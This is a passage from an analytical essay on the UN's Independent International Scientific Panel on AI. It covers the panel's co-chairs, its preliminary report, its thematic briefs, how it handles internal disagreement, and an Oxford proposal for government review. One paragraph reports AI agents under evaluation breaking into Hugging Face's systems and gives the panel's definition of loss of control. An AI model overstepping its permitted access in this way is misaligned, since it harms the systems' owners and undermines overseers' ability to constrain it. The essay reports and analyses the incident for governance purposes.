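The members elected Bengio and Maria Ressa as co-chairs at their first meeting, on 3 March 2026. The resolution requires one co-chair from a developed country and one from a developing country. Ressa, who won the Nobel Peace Prize, co-founded the Philippine news site Rappler and works on press freedom and the reliability of public information. Bengio has less formal power at the UN than he has over the Report, because he shares the post, his colleagues elected him to it, and no published rule gives him final say over the text.

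### The preliminary report and the briefs

The UN panel released its preliminary report on 1 July 2026, less than a week before governments met in Geneva for the UN's first Global Dialogue on AI Governance. The members had about three months to prepare it, in which they held one three-day meeting in person and more than 60 online. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* page lists seven domains:

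- the science of AI and where it is heading
- uses in science, health, education and agriculture
- the economy
- security, systems and the environment
- human rights, information and democracy
- culture, individual flourishing, autonomy and child safety
- management, governance and reliability

The resolution excludes military uses. Within civilian AI, the list is far broader than the 2026 Report's and includes several subjects that Bengio and his colleagues had dropped as separate risks. For example, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) found that a single company holds at least 80% of the world market at several steps in the supply chain for advanced AI. It also described a machine translation into Tigrinya, a language of Eritrea and northern Ethiopia, that turned "antibiotics" into "insecticides".

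Breadth and speed made it shallow. The seven domains take up about 18 pages in all, and the economy gets roughly one.

The UN panel's treatment of jobs shows what can go wrong at that length. The panel contrasted a relative fall in employment of about 15% among young Americans in occupations exposed to AI with the almost total lack of effect found in a Danish study, and concluded that the same technology can have different effects under different institutions. That may be true, but the studies also used different methods and examined different workers. The 2026 Report also includes American research that found no overall effect, which makes it harder to attribute the difference to the country.

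The preliminary report is also not an independent check on the Report, because it cites the 2026 Report for some of its central claims, including the evidence dilemma and the warning that assurances of safety depend largely on developers' goodwill. When a government finds the same point in both documents, that point often rests on a single judgment.

The UN panel has since published shorter papers called thematic briefs, which Oweke notes get less scientific scrutiny than the annual reports. The first came out on 21 September 2026 as an "advance unedited version". It examined an incident that summer in which AI agents that OpenAI was evaluating broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. In the press release for the brief, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together in 2026* (2026), Bengio said that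 a misaligned goal, the ability to pursue it and an environment that allowed it had come together "in a real system, not a laboratory".

The brief defines loss of control as when people "cannot reliably direct, constrain or stop" an autonomous system. This definition is much easier to meet than the 2026 Report's, which requires that regaining control be extremely costly or impossible. A reader of both could think the danger has grown when part of the change is in the wording. The brief does not predict a severe loss of control, but it also does not treat uncertainty about the future as a sign that AI will remain controllable.

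The UN Innovation Network listed a second brief, the *Thematic Brief on AI Capacity-Building*, on 20 November. It examined how countries can build the capacity to benefit from AI. It found that they do not need to develop leading models of their own, and that AI designed for specific tasks has already brought documented benefits in health and agriculture. The next annual report is due in time for the second Global Dialogue, in New York in May 2027.

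### What happens when its members disagree

The UN panel is mandated to document scientific disagreements as well as consensus, but the resolution sets no procedure for disagreements among its members. According to Oweke, who represented a bloc of 134 developing countries in UN talks on AI, governments could not agree on detailed principles and settled for a vague text. At the IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity, governments set the rules of procedure. The UN panel's co-chairs and vice-chairs have to write their own, and they do not appear to have published any.

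The closest thing to a rule is the disclaimer in the preliminary report, which describes the text as "a broad consensus among its members" and says that no member has to endorse every point. The members affirm their "broad, but not unilateral, agreement", presumably meaning "unanimous". The contents page lists no section for dissent, so a member who objected to a finding had less chance to say so publicly than Seoighe did in 2024.

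Tucker and colleagues criticised the UN panel over its independence and also accused it of smoothing over its disagreements. They asked it to publish how it defines consensus and handles minority views, and to adopt calibrated terms for confidence and uncertainty. These requests seem reasonable. The panel's 40 members include a child-rights scholar, a philosopher and a research director at Meta. They are unlikely to agree on much beyond generalities without negotiating the wording, and readers cannot see who gave way.

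The preliminary report does better with disagreements in the wider field. It has a section on questions the members could not answer with confidence, such as whether AI's productivity gains on individual tasks will add up to gains for whole economies. The section explains that forecasts vary because they rest on different assumptions about how widely people will adopt AI and how many new tasks it will create.

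### The Oxford proposal

Before the UN settled on its design, three Oxford researchers suggested a compromise between the IPCC's procedure and the Chair's final say. In *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, Morse, Trager and Lall (2025) proposed that a committee of 15 to 20 experts with no direct ties to industry or government draft an annual report. A council of 40 states, elected by the General Assembly for three-year terms, would then review it.

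Each sentence would stand as the experts wrote it unless a state won two-thirds of the council's votes (27 of 40) to change it. A state that lost the vote, or did not want to hold one, could add a dissenting footnote on its own. The researchers compared this to treaty reservations, which let a country join a treaty while rejecting particular paragraphs. Separate councils for industry and civil society could also add footnotes, but only if all their members agreed.

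Suppose the experts wrote that safeguards on the most capable models are easy to get around, and the United States and China both objected. In the IPCC, either government could block the sentence until the experts softened it. Under the Oxford rules, the two would need 25 more votes to change it. If they failed, the sentence would stay, with a footnote for each objection, and readers could judge for themselves why the two governments objected.

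The design has a weak point at the last step, when the council would also have to approve the finished report, by consensus if possible and otherwise by a two-thirds majority. Fourteen states could therefore block the whole report, even though they could not change its text. Morse and colleagues do not explain what would happen then. An obvious solution would be to publish the experts' text with a note of the vote.

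Oweke recalls that during the negotiations, developing countries wanted governments to have a light administrative role, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. The General Assembly settled on a panel rather than a council of states. Governments appoint its members but do not approve its findings.

### Speed or commitment

The best case for government approval is that it makes findings hard to disown. In August 2021, all 195 IPCC governments, including Saudi Arabia's, approved a summary that called it "unequivocal" that human influence had warmed the planet. A delegate who disputes this at a climate conference is contradicting a sentence their own government accepted. The approval meeting also makes officials read the text closely and question the authors face to face, which few ministers will do with a report they receive by email.

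But approval commits governments less than it seems to. In October 2018, they approved the summary of an IPCC report on 1.5°C of warming. Two months later, at a UN climate conference in Poland, the United States, Russia, Saudi Arabia and Kuwait refused to "welcome" the report. In January 2026, the Trump administration announced that the United States would leave the IPCC.

Giving the Chair the final say, by contrast, lets the text keep up with the technology without having to please anyone. Bengio could add his note on o3 within weeks of OpenAI's announcement. With line-by-line approval, he would have needed the consent of about thirty governments, some of which were competing with each other to build such systems. If they had insisted on a vaguer note, ministers would have been warned later and less clearly. The UN panel also moved quickly in September, when it published a brief on the Hugging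 Face incident in less time than the IPCC would have needed to agree on an outline.

The drawback is that nobody outside the project has to accept the Report's findings. A government can praise the Report and then ignore it without contradicting anything it has agreed to.

The American record suggests that procedure matters less to this problem than its designers might hope, because a government that does not want international findings will reject them however they are produced. The United States declined to endorse the 2026 Report, on which it had only an advisory role. It also objected to a UN panel whose text no government approves, and turned away from the IPCC, where it could contest every line of a summary.

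Speed therefore seems more important than government approval for a report on AI. A six-year cycle that began at Bletchley would end in late 2029, when most of the systems it described would be obsolete. But the Report could gain some commitment from governments without slowing down. The Chair could publish the full text as now, then ask governments at the next summit to approve a one-page summary of its main findings, using the two-thirds votes and dissenting footnotes that the Oxford researchers proposed. If the talks failed, ministers would still have the full text.
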